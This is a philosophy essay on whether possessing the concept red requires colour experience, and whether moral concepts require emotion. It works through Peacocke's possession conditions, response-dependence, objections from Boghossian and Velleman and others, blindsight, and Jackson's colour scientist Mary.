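# Must one see colours to have colour concepts, and feel emotions to have moral ones?

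## Concepts, possession conditions and responses

Philosophers of mind commonly use the word "concept" to mean a component of thoughts. Someone who thinks that dogs bark uses the concepts *dog* and *bark*, and uses *dog* again in thinking that dogs bite. Margolis and Laurence (2023) say in *Concepts* that this much is relatively uncontroversial, but philosophers disagree about what concepts are and what a person needs in order to have one. Perhaps nobody can have the concept *red* without having seen colours, or the concept *wrong* without having felt something like anger or guilt.

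In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that there is nothing more to a concept than what a thinker must be disposed to do in thought in order to have it. A statement of these dispositions is the concept's *possession condition*. For *red*, Peacocke's condition includes a disposition to judge things red based on how they look, which ties the concept to colour experience. Other philosophers tie evaluative concepts to emotions. Neo-sentimentalists, for instance, hold that to judge something to have a value is to judge that a certain emotion towards it is fitting.

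### Telling concepts apart

In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne (2021) notes that the word "concept" is used for mental symbols, bodies of information, abilities to recognise things and word meanings, among other things, and remarks that theorists who use it have "endless possibilities" to talk past one another. For Peacocke, a concept is a way of thinking of something, and we can think of the same thing in several ways.

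The standard example comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. Nobody learns anything from the thought that the morning star is the morning star, but it was a discovery that the morning star is the evening star. So there are two concepts of one planet. Peacocke turns the example into a test, on which concepts C and D are distinct if and only if there are two complete thoughts that differ only in that one contains C where the other contains D, and one of them is potentially informative while the other is not.

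Peacocke never says precisely what "potentially informative" means. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, suggests on his behalf that a thought is uninformative if anyone who entertains it must recognise that it is true. The lecture notes *Frege’s theory of sense* give a similar criterion for when two sentences differ in "cognitive significance": a rational person who understands both could, say, believe one without believing the other.

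A property, like a planet, can be thought of through more than one concept. For example, being water and being H2O are the same property, but people had the concept *water* long before anyone had the concept *H2O* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Primary and Secondary Qualities*). Two people can therefore agree correctly about which things have a property while using different concepts of it.

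The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the test unsound. In *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book, he imagines a man called Jones who dies in an explosion because he did not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. Jones would have found it very informative to learn that what is inflammable is flammable. But the words are synonyms, so if concepts are word meanings, they express one concept. The natural reply is that Jones did not fully understand one of the words, and that only the reactions of people who fully understand should count. Fodor anticipates this reply and objects that it presupposes synonymy, which was part of what needed explaining. He may be right that the test cannot define sameness of concept from scratch, but it still separates *morning star* from *evening star*, a difference nobody attributes to a poor grasp of English.

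### The general form, and the case of "and"

Peacocke's accounts of particular concepts all take one form:

> Concept F is the unique concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must meet condition A(C).

"C" is a variable, and "A(C)" stands for a description of what the thinker does with whatever concept replaces C. To avoid circularity, Peacocke does not allow the description to credit the thinker with thoughts that contain F, since the thinker would then need the concept in order to meet the condition for having it. The description may still mention things that are F. For example, a philosopher stating the condition for *red* can say that there is a red tomato in front of the thinker, but cannot assume that the thinker believes it is red.

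Conjunction, the concept that the word "and" expresses, shows the form at work. The condition mentions three kinds of step in reasoning:

- from *p* and *q* as separate premises, to *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q*, to *p*
- from *p* C *q*, to *q*

Conjunction is the unique concept C such that, to possess it, a thinker must find steps of these forms *primitively compelling*, and must find them so because they have these forms. The last requirement excludes someone who has only learned habits of inference about weather, and so will go from "it is cold and it is raining" to "it is raining" but won't take the same step when the subject is money.

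Peacocke calls a step "primitively compelling" when it meets three conditions. The thinker finds the step compelling, does not find it so because of having inferred it from other premises or principles, and need not, in order to possess the concept, treat the step's correctness as answerable to anything else. The step from "*p* and *q*" to "*p*" is compelling in this way. A theorem of logic that a student accepts because the textbook proves it is not, even if the student is completely convinced, because the conviction rests on the proof and the student would have to think again if the proof turned out to have a gap.

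Ludwig points out that the clauses explain "primitively" but not "compelling". He also sees a threat of circularity. To find a step compelling because of its form, it seems, one must recognise the form, and this requires already seeing two thoughts as joined by some connective, which is fairly advanced. Peacocke could deny that the thinker has to recognise anything and say only that the form explains the thinker's reaction, but Ludwig thinks it then becomes unclear what finding a step primitively compelling amounts to. The difficulty is real, but it mostly concerns whether one could explain concept possession without taking any concepts for granted, and a philosopher who wants to know what *red* or *wrong* requires can take many others for granted.

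### From possession to reference

A possession condition describes a thinker who has a concept, but the concept also refers to something in the world. Peacocke links the two with the rule that a concept refers to whatever would make the judgements and inferences in its possession condition correct.

For conjunction one can work this out by hand, given that the steps never lead from truth to falsehood. The first kind of step leads from *p* and *q* to *p* C *q*, so *p* C *q* must be true when *p* and *q* are both true. The second kind leads from *p* C *q* to *p*, so *p* C *q* must be false when *p* is false. The third kind gives the same result when *q* is false. So *p* C *q* is true when both parts are true and false otherwise, which is the truth table for "and".

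Without the third kind of step, the answer is no longer unique, because nothing settles what happens when *p* is true and *q* is false. The concept could refer to ordinary conjunction or to a function that always takes the truth value of *p*. Ludwig raises a similar worry about Peacocke's whole approach. Peacocke has to assume that a concept's role in thought, together with the world, leaves only one candidate for its reference. Ludwig finds this extremely implausible as a general claim and sees no argument for it in the book. He says conjunction is one of the cases most favourable to the assumption.

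The reference of a perceptual concept depends more on the world. If possessing *red* involves judging things red when they look a certain way, then *red* refers to the property that makes those judgements correct when perception is going well. Ludwig suggests a weaker rule even for these concepts, on which the reference must make the thinker's practice rational but need not make every judgement true, since an experience can be a good reason for a belief without guaranteeing that the belief is true.

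Peacocke holds that to meet a concept's possession condition is to know what it is for something to be the concept's reference. From this he derives Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint. By this principle, someone who has the concept *dog* and can think of Rex can think that Rex is a dog, even if the question has never come up. A thinker who could apply the concept only to a fixed list of animals would not know what it is for an arbitrary thing to be a dog.

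### Thinking with a concept one only partly grasps

People often think and talk with concepts they have not mastered. The best-known example is a patient described in Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979). The patient has many ordinary, true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better than having liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

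Burge then imagines that the patient's body, sensations, behaviour and words are exactly the same, but that he lives in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. In that community, Burge argues, the word does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. So what someone believes can depend on how the people around them use words. It also follows that the patient in the original story did believe, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh, although he did not know something basic about what arthritis is.

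The doctor has *full possession* of the concept, which means meeting its whole possession condition. The patient uses the concept *deferentially*. He grasps it only in part and relies on others who grasp it fully, as his readiness to be corrected shows. If he had insisted that he meant something else by the word, there would be more reason to think he had a different concept.

Peacocke accepts Burge's point but, as Ludwig notes, must then allow that a person can have a belief without possessing every concept in it. The informativeness test also needs a limit. "Arthritis occurs only in joints" is informative to the patient, and if that counted, we would have to distinguish two concepts whenever someone only partly understood one.

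Some philosophers use "having a concept" for the weaker condition. Byrne, following Fodor, says that to have the concept *dog* is just to be able to think about dogs as such, so anyone who believes anything about dogs as such has it. On this usage, the patient simply has the concept *arthritis*. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, singles out what he calls determinate possession, which is understanding the concept, as the most important kind. Much of this disagreement is verbal, since both sides can say that the patient and the doctor have beliefs about arthritis, and that the doctor understands something the patient does not.

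Fodor has a deeper objection. People who have the concept *dog* can do many things that others cannot, including inferring that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, and he doubts that anyone can say which of these abilities belong to the concept and which merely accompany it. Even the step from "dog" to "animal" would fail, he notes (the example is Hilary Putnam's), if dogs turned out to be Martian robots, and we could reject the step and still have the concept. If he is right, there is no fact about what the whole possession condition for *dog* contains. This seems persuasive for *dog* but much less so for "and", because it is hard to see what would be left of the concept in someone who rejected all three kinds of step. We have to argue about colour and value case by case, asking whether seeing, or feeling, belongs to the concept or only usually accompanies it.

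### Three claims about responses

Discussions of colour and value often appeal to "response-dependence". Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989 for concepts that satisfy a certain kind of equivalence knowable by reflection alone, such as that something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Writers have since applied the term to concepts, words and properties, and it can be unclear which of three different claims they are making.

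- *A property depends on responses.* What it is for a thing to have the property is for it to produce, or to merit, a certain response in us.
- *A concept is about responses.* Whoever uses the concept is thinking of the response.
- *Having a concept requires having a response.* Nobody fully possesses the concept without being disposed to respond in that way.

A *response-dependent property* is one that the claim about properties is true of. A *response-dependent concept* is one that a person can fully possess only by having, or thinking about, a certain response.

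The claim about properties concerns what explains what. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, compares red with square. Under normal conditions, square things look square and red things look red. But normal observers' verdicts merely reflect which things are square, whereas it is at least tempting to say that they determine which things are red. The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

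People can think of a response-dependent property without thinking of, or having, any response. Being disgusting is probably such a property, since it is hard to see what else could make a thing disgusting but its tendency to disgust. A clerk in a food laboratory who has never felt disgust might think of this property only as "whatever code 7 on the form stands for". The clerk's concept picks out a response-dependent property, but it does so by reference to a form, and possessing it takes no disgust. Even the ordinary word "disgusting" does not settle whether the concept involves a response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, some philosophers regard the link between such properties and our responses as a necessary truth that reflection alone does not reveal, and so are not committed to any claim about the concept.

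The concept *the surface property that normally makes things look red to people* is connected to responses only in being about them. Anyone who uses it is thinking about human experience. But the property it picks out may be a way of reflecting light, which tomatoes would have had even if eyes had never evolved, and a person blind from birth could use the concept without difficulty.

The concept of conjunction shows that having a concept can require a response even when the other two claims are false. To have this concept, one must find certain inferences compelling, which is a response in a broad sense, though an intellectual one. But "it is cold and it is raining" is about the weather, and its truth does not depend on anyone finding anything compelling.

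The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit treats colour in much the same way. On his account, people begin by calling things red when they look red. They intend to talk about a single objective property, so when they disagree they look for something to discount, such as bad light or an unusual eye. Favourable conditions are those that remain once such factors have been discounted. Something is then red if and only if it would look red under favourable conditions, and anyone who understands the practice can know this without further investigation. But Pettit (2005) writes in *Response-Dependence Theories* that the property itself may be physical, such as a certain profile of surface reflectance. The experiences explain how the word came to refer to that property, but they are not part of the property itself.

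Menzies, in *Possibility and Conceivability*, uses Peacocke's terms to contrast Pettit with Johnston. Johnston's equivalence follows from the conditions under which the concept applies, while Pettit's sums up the conditions for possessing it, which include having colour sensations and correcting for them. Menzies thinks one merit of Pettit's version is that ordinary speakers need no idea of a "normal observer"; they only have to see and accept correction. It also preserves the common-sense causal explanation that a tomato looks red because it is red. Johnston's version puts this at risk, because it is unclear whether the explanation survives if being red just is being disposed to look red, though philosophers still argue over this.

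Yates sets Pettit's theory aside in his survey because he thinks it has no consequences for what properties are like. That is a reason to prefer the theory if we want to know what a thinker needs to have a concept.

Philosophers can disagree about what colours and values are without disagreeing about what it takes to have concepts of them. Suppose surgeons swapped everybody's sensations of red and green overnight. If red is whatever gives normal observers a certain sensation, grass would be red in the morning. Many philosophers dislike that result and tie colours to observers as they actually are now, so that grass stays green and merely looks red. They treat goodness the same way, to avoid saying that cruelty to animals would become good if everyone came to approve of it. Yates accepts that the colours would change but is less sure about values. Either view of grass is compatible with either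 answer about whether a blind person can have the concept *green*.

So if wrongness depends on human feeling, it does not follow that a person without the feeling lacks the concept *wrong*. The clerk with the form is a counterexample to that pattern of argument. And if wrongness is as independent of us as squareness, it does not follow that feeling is irrelevant to understanding the word. To find out what part feeling plays, one has to look at the possession condition directly.

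John Locke held in 1690 that words cannot give a blind man the idea of a colour. He told of a blind man who concluded, after much study, that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. David Hume agreed about the blind in 1748, and also thought that a man of mild manners can form no idea of settled revenge or cruelty.

The part in doubt is Hume's extension, on which feeling is related to the concepts *disgusting* and *wrong* as seeing is to *red*. A colour scientist who has never seen a colour lacks the relevant experience, and a person with psychopathy or a computer program trained on human moral verdicts may lack the relevant emotion. Such a thinker may lack the concept altogether, may grasp it in part and rely on others, as Burge's patient does, or may have a different concept of the same property.

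## The concept red and the perceiver who judges by sight

An *observational concept* is one whose possession condition requires judging directly on the basis of perceptual experience. *Red* is a standard example. Someone with a ripe tomato in front of them judges that it is red by looking at it, not by working it out from its weight or from what other people say. Peacocke's condition for *red* in *A Study of Concepts* describes what such a person is disposed to do, both when they can look and when they can't.

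### A tomato in daylight, in green light and in a box

The condition uses the term *red′* ("red-prime"), Peacocke's name for the property that a region of your visual field has when you have the experience that red things normally produce. In outline, *red* is the unique concept C such that, to possess it, a thinker must satisfy two clauses:

- *Perceptual clause.* Suppose an experience lets the thinker pick out an object as "that one", and presents it in a red′ region of the visual field. If the thinker takes the viewing conditions to be normal and takes their own eyes to be working properly, they are disposed to judge that the object is C, and to judge this because the experience presents it in that way.
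- *General clause.* In every other case, the thinker is disposed to judge that an object is C when they take it to have the physical property (if there is one) that makes objects produce such experiences in normal conditions.

Suppose Nora looks at a ripe tomato at midday. Seeing it lets her think of it as "that tomato". Peacocke calls this a "perceptual-demonstrative mode of presentation" (quoted by Ludwig), a way of thinking of a thing that depends on perceiving it. The tomato occupies a red′ region of her visual field, and nothing makes her suspect the light or her eyes. If she has the concept *red*, she is disposed to judge that the tomato is red.

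We should judge Nora's grasp of colour concepts given what she believes about the viewing conditions. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, describe a white patch that looks green because a small green spotlight shines on it. If Nora did not know about the spotlight, she would wrongly judge that the patch is green, but her grasp of *green* would be sound. Similarly, if she wrongly suspected that someone had hidden a red lamp above her kitchen table, she might refuse to say what colour the tomato is, and that would not count against her grasp of *red*.

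A small child can think that a tomato is red but probably has no beliefs about viewing conditions, so "takes the conditions to be normal" should not be read as requiring such beliefs. In his sketch of a similar clause for *square*, Peacocke describes a thinker "taking his experience at face value", which a child can do simply by not doubting anything. Ludwig objects that the sketch still seems to require the thinker to have many attitudes. His objection counts against any attempt to explain thought without mentioning attitudes, but it doesn't show that the clause is wrong about *red*.

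The requirement about reasons rules out someone with normal sight who ignores how things look and calls a thing red only when a pocket colour meter beeps. Whenever a tomato is in front of him in daylight, his visual field has a red′ region and he judges that the tomato is red. But he judges it because of the beep, so he does not satisfy the perceptual clause.

Nora now carries the tomato into a cellar where the only lamp is green. The tomato reflects little green light, so it looks almost black. The perceptual clause no longer applies, since the region is not red′ and Nora knows the light is odd. But she believes that carrying a tomato downstairs does not change its surface, so she relies on the general clause and still thinks the tomato is red.

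She might even recognise the colour by sight in the cellar. Byrne and Hilbert give the example of a green car that looks grey in the artificial light of an underground garage. A driver can still tell by looking that it is green, because no car is really that peculiar shade of grey. The driver relies on what they know about cars and garages, so this case too falls under the general clause, even though the driver is looking straight at the car.

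Finally, Nora shuts the tomato in a box, where nobody can see it. She can't think of it as "that tomato" on the basis of a present experience, but she can think of it as "the tomato in the box". She is still disposed to judge that it is red.

The tomato in the box helps to settle what the concept *red* refers to. On Peacocke's rule, a concept refers to whatever would make the judgements in its possession condition correct. Nora's judgement in the kitchen would be correct if *red* referred either to a lasting property of the tomato's surface or to the property of producing a red′ experience in somebody at that moment. The perceptual clause alone would leave both possibilities open, just as removing one of the three kinds of inference for "and" left its reference open. But the tomato in the box is not producing an experience in anybody, so if Nora is right that it is red, *red* must refer to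 the lasting property.

The general clause also handles an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, which Byrne and Hilbert discuss. There could surely be a yellow object that instantly killed anyone who looked at it. It would never look yellow to anybody, which creates a difficulty for the theory that being yellow is just being disposed to look yellow. The corresponding clause for *yellow* avoids this difficulty because a thinker can take the deadly object to have the same kind of surface as a lemon.

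The general clause is still unsatisfying in one respect. It seems to imply that every four-year-old who knows that the tomato in the box is red is thinking about the physical causes of colour experience. Peacocke's later account does better on this point.

### Why the condition mentions red′

A simpler condition would leave out red′ and require the thinker to judge that things are red when they look red. Peacocke avoids this because of a problem he set out in *Colour concepts and colour experience* (1984). Visual experience seems to have a special place in explaining what it is for something to be red, which suggests that we should start from looking red. But nobody fully understands the compound phrase "looks red" without understanding "red", so the explanation is circular.

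His solution depends on a distinction from his book *Sense and Content* (1983). Imagine two trees of the same height beside a straight road, one twice as far away as the other. You see them as equally tall, but in a sense the nearer tree takes up more of your visual field. Peacocke concludes that, besides representing the world as being a certain way, an experience has *sensational properties*. The size of the region that a tree takes up in the visual field is one of them, and red′ is another. On this approach, to be red is, roughly, to be disposed to produce red′ regions in people's visual fields under normal conditions. This explanation uses the term "red′" but not the word "red".

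Perhaps nobody could understand the term "red′" without already having the concept *red*, since we introduced red′ as the property that goes with the experience that *red* things normally produce. Peacocke argues in the 1984 paper that this does not make the account circular, because the person who has to understand "red′" is the philosopher giving the theory, who already has the concept *red*. Nora only has to have the experiences. In the same way, the condition for "and" mentions steps that a thinker finds primitively compelling, but many people who reason perfectly well with "and" have never heard the phrase "primitively compelling".

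Smith (1986), in *Peacocke on red and red′*, agrees that a definition could work like this in principle but denies that Peacocke's does. Peacocke had said that the definition is justified if one can use red′ to specify what it is to possess the concept *red*. Smith finds two attempts to do this and argues that both fail. He thinks Peacocke shows only that red′ can be used to construct a concept that captures the "constitutive role" of *red*, which does not meet Peacocke's own standard for a definition. He suggests that perhaps we should side with philosophers such as Colin McGinn and stop trying to define colour concepts.

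If Smith is right, Peacocke loses his definition, but the account in *A Study of Concepts* can probably stand without it. As Ludwig points out, by 1992 Peacocke is trying only to say what it takes to possess the concept *red*, not to reduce it to anything else. A specification of the concept's role is more or less what he needs for that. Someone who agrees with McGinn that *red* has no definition can still accept both clauses.

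A more basic worry is whether the property red′ exists at all. In *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, Byrne discusses an argument of G. E. Moore's about the parallel case of blue. Moore thought that "blue" means something very different when we say it of a tie than when we say it of an after-image, the patch of colour one sees with closed eyes after staring at something bright. If so, there would be a second property for the second meaning to stand for. Byrne replies that "My afterimage and this tie are both exactly the same shade of blue" seems unproblematically true, but would seem false if "blue" had two meanings.

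This counts against Moore, but Peacocke does not need "red" to be ambiguous in English, since "red′" is a technical term he introduced. Byrne leaves aside Peacocke's arguments for sensational properties, which philosophers have also disputed. One could, for instance, accept Peacocke's description of the two trees and say that the experience simply represents the nearer tree as filling a wider angle from where one stands.

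The possession condition needs some way to pick out the experiences that normally lead people to judge that things are red, without assuming that those people already use the concept *red* in having them. It doesn't need a special property of the visual field for this. *Physicalist Theories of Color*, a later paper by the philosophers Paul Boghossian and David Velleman, describes one way to do without it. They call the circle "not insuperable", because people can learn to attach the phrase "looks red" directly to a kind of visual experience, as one attaches a name to a person. People can then use the phrase as a label without first working out what "red" contributes to it. A theorist who dislikes red′ could use "looks red" in this way instead, without changing what the clauses require of Nora.

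### Whether colours look like dispositions

Boghossian and Velleman, better known in this debate as critics, attack *dispositionalism* in *Colour as a Secondary Quality* (1989). On this view, to be red is to be disposed to look a certain way to people. They distinguish a version in which "looks red" has its ordinary meaning from one they attribute to Peacocke, in which it describes an intrinsic feature of the visual appearance.

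Their best-known argument against the ordinary version is a regress. Suppose that red is the disposition to look red. Then a fire engine that looks red looks disposed to look red. If we replace the last "red" with the same account, the fire engine looks disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on. We never reach a colour that the fire engine appears to have, so nobody could see what colour it is.

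Byrne and Hilbert reply convincingly that, if the theory is true, all these longer and longer phrases stand for one property, red. Someone looking at a fire engine has only to see that property, not run through the descriptions of it, just as someone who sees water in a glass does not also have to see that it is H2O. Peacocke does not need this reply, because he describes the experience as red′ rather than as an experience of something red, so the regress never begins.

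Boghossian and Velleman also have two objections that apply to both versions. One is that if colours looked like dispositions, they would seem to come on with the light, as a lamp does. But when we switch on a light in a dark room, the colours of things look as if they had been there all along. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because things can have dispositions before anything triggers them. A glass is fragile before anybody drops it, and a sugar lump is soluble while it is still in the bowl. So if a tomato did look disposed to affect us in a certain way, it need not seem to acquire that disposition when the light came on.

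After-images raise a harder objection. When a flash leaves a red spot before your eyes, you do not take the spot to be an object in the room. It seems to exist only as long as you see it, so it can hardly look disposed to appear red to other people, or to you tomorrow. Yet it seems to have the same quality as a red fire hydrant. Boghossian and Velleman point out that a child who can name the colours of things needs no further lessons to name the colour of an after-image. So the quality we see in the hydrant is not a disposition either.

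Peacocke can explain what the two experiences have in common, since both involve a red′ region. He can also explain why Nora does not look for a red object after the flash. The perceptual clause applies only when an experience presents an object, and she does not take the spot to be one. But his explanation makes it tempting to say that red′ is the quality we seem to see on the hydrant's surface, and the hydrant doesn't have it. Boghossian and Velleman believe something close to this. They side with Galileo, who thought that colours exist only in the perceiver, and they conclude that ordinary colour experience is systematically mistaken.

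One can resist this conclusion because a thing may look red, and red may be a disposition, without the thing's looking as if it has a disposition. The same point helps against Boghossian and Velleman's objection to *physicalism* about colour, the view that red is a physical property, such as reflecting light in one of a certain class of ways. They object that we would then need a laboratory to find out whether two tomatoes even appear to have the same colour. But people could tell by sight whether two glasses appeared to contain the same liquid long before anyone knew any chemistry.

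It is not clear that either side has won this argument, and Peacocke's account of possession does not depend on the result. Boghossian and Velleman allow that, even if colour experience is one large mistake, people are right to follow a convention of describing things as red when they appear red under standard conditions. They would expect Nora to say the same things as Peacocke expects her to say about the tomato in the kitchen, the cellar and the box. Peacocke would add that her judgements are true, because his rule for finding a concept's reference assigns one that makes them true. Boghossian and Velleman reject that kind of charity for colour. So they disagree with him about what *red* refers to, or whether it refers to anything that tomatoes have, but they could still agree with him about what a person must be disposed to do to have the concept.

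Byrne and Hilbert have a different suspicion, that theories of this family owe much of their appeal to a false picture of perception. On this picture, we work out the colours of things from the distinctive mental effects they have on us, as a doctor works out an illness from a rash. The perceptual clause could encourage that picture, with red′ in place of the rash. But it doesn't require Nora, who is attending to the tomato, to notice that part of her visual field is red′ or to infer anything from this.

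### Experiences of shades and experiences of red

The perceptual clause assumes that red things normally produce a certain kind of experience. In *Are There Visual Experiences of Red?*, Butterfill doubts this. He accepts that things look different when they differ in shade, but he doubts that such an experience exists for the category *red*, which includes scarlet, crimson and the colour of bricks. He opposes what he calls the simplest story of how people come to know about such categories, which is that red things all look a certain way and that their looking that way enables us to think about redness.

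Butterfill draws part of his evidence from children. From about four months or earlier, infants can tell some colour categories apart by sight. But the categories adults can visually discriminate depend on their colour words, which vary widely between languages, so the infants' categories are generally not the ones they will later name. Butterfill also cites a study by Anna Franklin and her colleagues of children learning their first colour words. He reports that the more accurately the children used the words, the worse they were at visually discriminating the categories the words stand for. He infers that children learn the words before they come to see the categories. The study may not support this inference, since its title is *Color Term Knowledge Does Not Affect Categorical Perception of Color in Toddlers*.

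The evidence from adults is more direct. Any two things that differ in colour category also differ in shade, so it is hard to tell which difference makes them look different. Researchers therefore use a series of shades in which every neighbouring pair looks equally similar. They can then compare a step within a category, from one blue to another, with an equal step across a boundary, from a blue to a green. People tell the colours apart faster and more accurately when the step crosses a boundary. If the category had a look of its own, people should also judge the blue and the green less alike than the two blues, and be less inclined to group them together. In the studies that Butterfill cites, neither happened. He takes this as evidence that there is no such thing as looking red over and above looking scarlet, crimson or some other shade.

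He is careful about how much this proves. There were few studies, and he lists suspending judgement as one reasonable response. He also accepts that category makes some difference to what an experience is like overall, and denies only that the difference is in visual appearance.

Even if he is right, we can keep the perceptual clause by counting a region as red′ when it has any of the looks that red things normally produce. These looks need only have in common that people who have the concept *red* respond to them in the same way. It then matters less whether children learn the words before they see the categories. Fodor, whom Butterfill quotes as a supporter of the simplest story, was explaining how thinkers come to be able to think about red at all, whereas the clause describes what someone does who already has the concept. A person might acquire it through words, looks or a mixture of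 the two.

If experience supplies only the shades, however, Nora has to learn from other speakers where red stops and orange begins. A person with excellent colour vision whose language draws the line elsewhere would have a slightly different concept, even if everything looked the same to them both. Seeing colours would be necessary for having the concept *red*, as Peacocke holds, but far from sufficient.

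### What experience contributes

Peacocke's clauses make colour experience necessary for the concept *red* without explaining why. In a footnote to *Observational Concepts and Experience* (2016), Ivanov says that on Peacocke's 1992 view the link between experience and concept seems to be a matter of "brute metaphysical necessity". The British philosopher John Campbell offers an explanation.

Campbell begins with a difficulty for philosophers such as John McDowell, who hold that having an experience is already an exercise of concepts. Campbell asks why, if that is so, experience should be fundamental to having concepts. Reading a newspaper also exercises concepts, and nobody thinks that newspapers are the basis of our understanding of the world. Experience can explain how people have a concept at all only if it comes before the use of the concept. Peacocke's account meets this condition, since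 a region of Nora's visual field can be red′ whether or not she has any colour concepts.

Blindsight is a more serious problem for Peacocke. Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet visual information about objects there can influence what they believe. Philosophers have imagined an idealised *blindseer*, who spontaneously forms true beliefs about what is in front of her as quickly and reliably as a sighted person does, although there is nothing it is like for her to see. Suppose her beliefs extend to colour, so that when a tomato is in front of her, she finds herself believing that it has the property other people call red. She satisfies every part of the perceptual clause except the part about a red′ region, and it is fair to ask why that part should matter.

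Campbell's answer, as Ivanov reconstructs it, is that the blindseer does not know what she is thinking about. Campbell develops the argument for thoughts about particular objects, such as "that cup". The blindseer can reach for the cup and point to it, but in one clear sense she does not know what she is reaching for. Someone who consciously attends to the cup does know, and this knowledge is part of thinking of it as "that cup". On this view, seeing red things likewise lets us know which property the concept *red* refers to. Experience is therefore necessary because the concept involves knowledge that only experience provides.

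Ivanov agrees that having *red* takes substantial knowledge of what it refers to. He thinks this knowledge is the ability to work out, by reflection alone, what the property essentially is, rather than acquaintance with the property, like the acquaintance one gets with a cup by looking at it. The experiences that matter in his argument are those of seeing coloured things under the best viewing conditions. Requiring this ability seems to ask a great deal of ordinary perceivers, given how much philosophers with good eyesight disagree about what colours are. Ivanov tries to lighten the demand by requiring only modest and imperfect knowledge of the property's essence.

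Peacocke could reply to the case of the blindseer without borrowing from either of them. The perceptual clause requires a thinker to judge for the reason that the object looks a certain way. Nora has such a reason. The blindseer simply finds herself with a belief, and if asked why she held it, she could only mention how often such beliefs had been right before. On this reply, experience matters because it gives Nora's judgement a kind of justification that the blindseer's belief lacks. Many philosophers find that plausible as a point about justification. Campbell would object that we should first explain how Nora can have the thought at all, and only then ask whether she has good grounds for it.

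### Tacit knowledge of what red refers to

Peacocke's later work moves somewhat closer to Campbell's view. In *Truly Understood* (2008), he holds that a concept's *fundamental reference rule*, the basic condition a thing must meet to be what the concept refers to, makes it the concept it is. The publisher's description contrasts this sharply with theories that identify a concept by its role in thought, and Ludwig had classed the 1992 account as one of these. Witmer's (2009) review, also called *Truly Understood*, nevertheless presents the book as continuous with Peacocke's earlier work. Its main claim is that one cannot explain what it is to possess a concept without appealing to reference and truth, and that these play a larger part in the explanation than philosophers usually suppose.

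The case of "and" shows how the later account differs from the 1992 one. In the 1992 account, a thinker has the concept because they find certain inferences compelling, and the truth table follows from those inferences. In the later account, the thinker finds the inferences compelling because they tacitly grasp the rule that *p and q* is true just when *p* is true and *q* is true. This tacit knowledge is like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Most English speakers would never say "a wooden old big table", but very few could state the rule it breaks.

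A rule of this type for *red* would be roughly that a thing is red if and only if it has the same colour as things one sees in having experiences of *this* kind, when one sees them as they are. Nora has never put this into words, but if she tacitly grasps it, we can explain everything she does with the tomato. In the kitchen, her experience shows her a thing with that colour. In the cellar, she ignores the tomato's looking black because she thinks she is not seeing it as it is. In the box, the tomato is red if it still has the colour it had on the table, and she has no reason to think its colour has changed.

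Both clauses now seem to follow from one rule, which is better than listing them separately. The rule also removes the awkwardness in the general clause, because a four-year-old who thinks that the tomato in the box is red need not have any thoughts about the physical causes of experience. It is enough that the child can tacitly think of one thing as having the same colour as another.

The old rule against circularity still applies. A theorist who said that Nora tacitly knows that red things are the *red* ones would credit her with the concept that needed explaining. So the theorist has to describe her knowledge through the experience itself, as "this kind" does in the rule above. This account depends heavily on experience, which serves as the sample with which Nora compares everything else.

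On the 1992 account, a thinker without the experience fails the perceptual clause, and there is nothing more to explain. On the later account, one has to ask what she tacitly knows about the concept's reference. The blindseer can pick out the same property by a rule of her own, perhaps that a thing is red if it has the property that causes a certain sort of belief in her. Her concept would still differ from Nora's, because she has no experience to supply the sample. If she gained conscious sight, she could learn something by discovering that the two concepts pick out the same property.

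The later account also better accommodates people who have the experience but have lost some of the usual dispositions. Suppose a neurologist wrongly persuades Nora that her colour vision has become too unreliable to trust, and she stops judging by sight that anything is red. The 1992 account can accommodate her, since its perceptual clause applies only to thinkers who trust their eyes. It is harder to apply to a philosopher who trusts her eyes but has convinced herself that nothing is coloured, so that she looks at the tomato in good light and declines to judge that it is red. On the later account, the philosopher may still have the concept, because she still has the tacit knowledge and her theory only stops her from acting on it.

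## Thinkers who lack colour experience or reject colour judgements

The perceptual clause in Peacocke's condition for having the concept *red* requires a thinker to judge things to be red on the basis of colour experience. A philosopher who sees a ripe tomato in good light but declines to call it red has the relevant experience but doesn't meet this requirement. Nor does a colour scientist who has never seen a colour, even though the scientist can judge by other means that the tomato is red. So either both lack the concept, or the clause is too demanding.

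### The scientist and her spectrometer

The best-known scientist of this kind is Mary, whom the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary has always lived in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything about colour and vision that she can from books, lectures and black-and-white television. Jackson used the story to argue that physics leaves out some facts. To bring out the question about concepts, we can give Mary a spectrometer, which measures how much light an object reflects at each wavelength. Assistants put objects into a sealed chamber, and the spectrometer prints a tick whenever an object reflects light in one of the ways that make things look red. Mary can now tell ripe tomatoes from green ones as reliably as Nora does by looking.

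Mary does well on Peacocke's general clause, because she knows which physical properties make things look red to people. But she fails the perceptual clause, as a variant of the story shows. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, discusses Marianna, a similar scientist whom Martine Nida-Rümelin invented. Marianna leaves her colourless room for one with random, unlabelled splashes of paint on the walls. She has no reason to doubt the light or her eyes, but she may well be unable to say which splash is red, whereas Nora could tell by looking.

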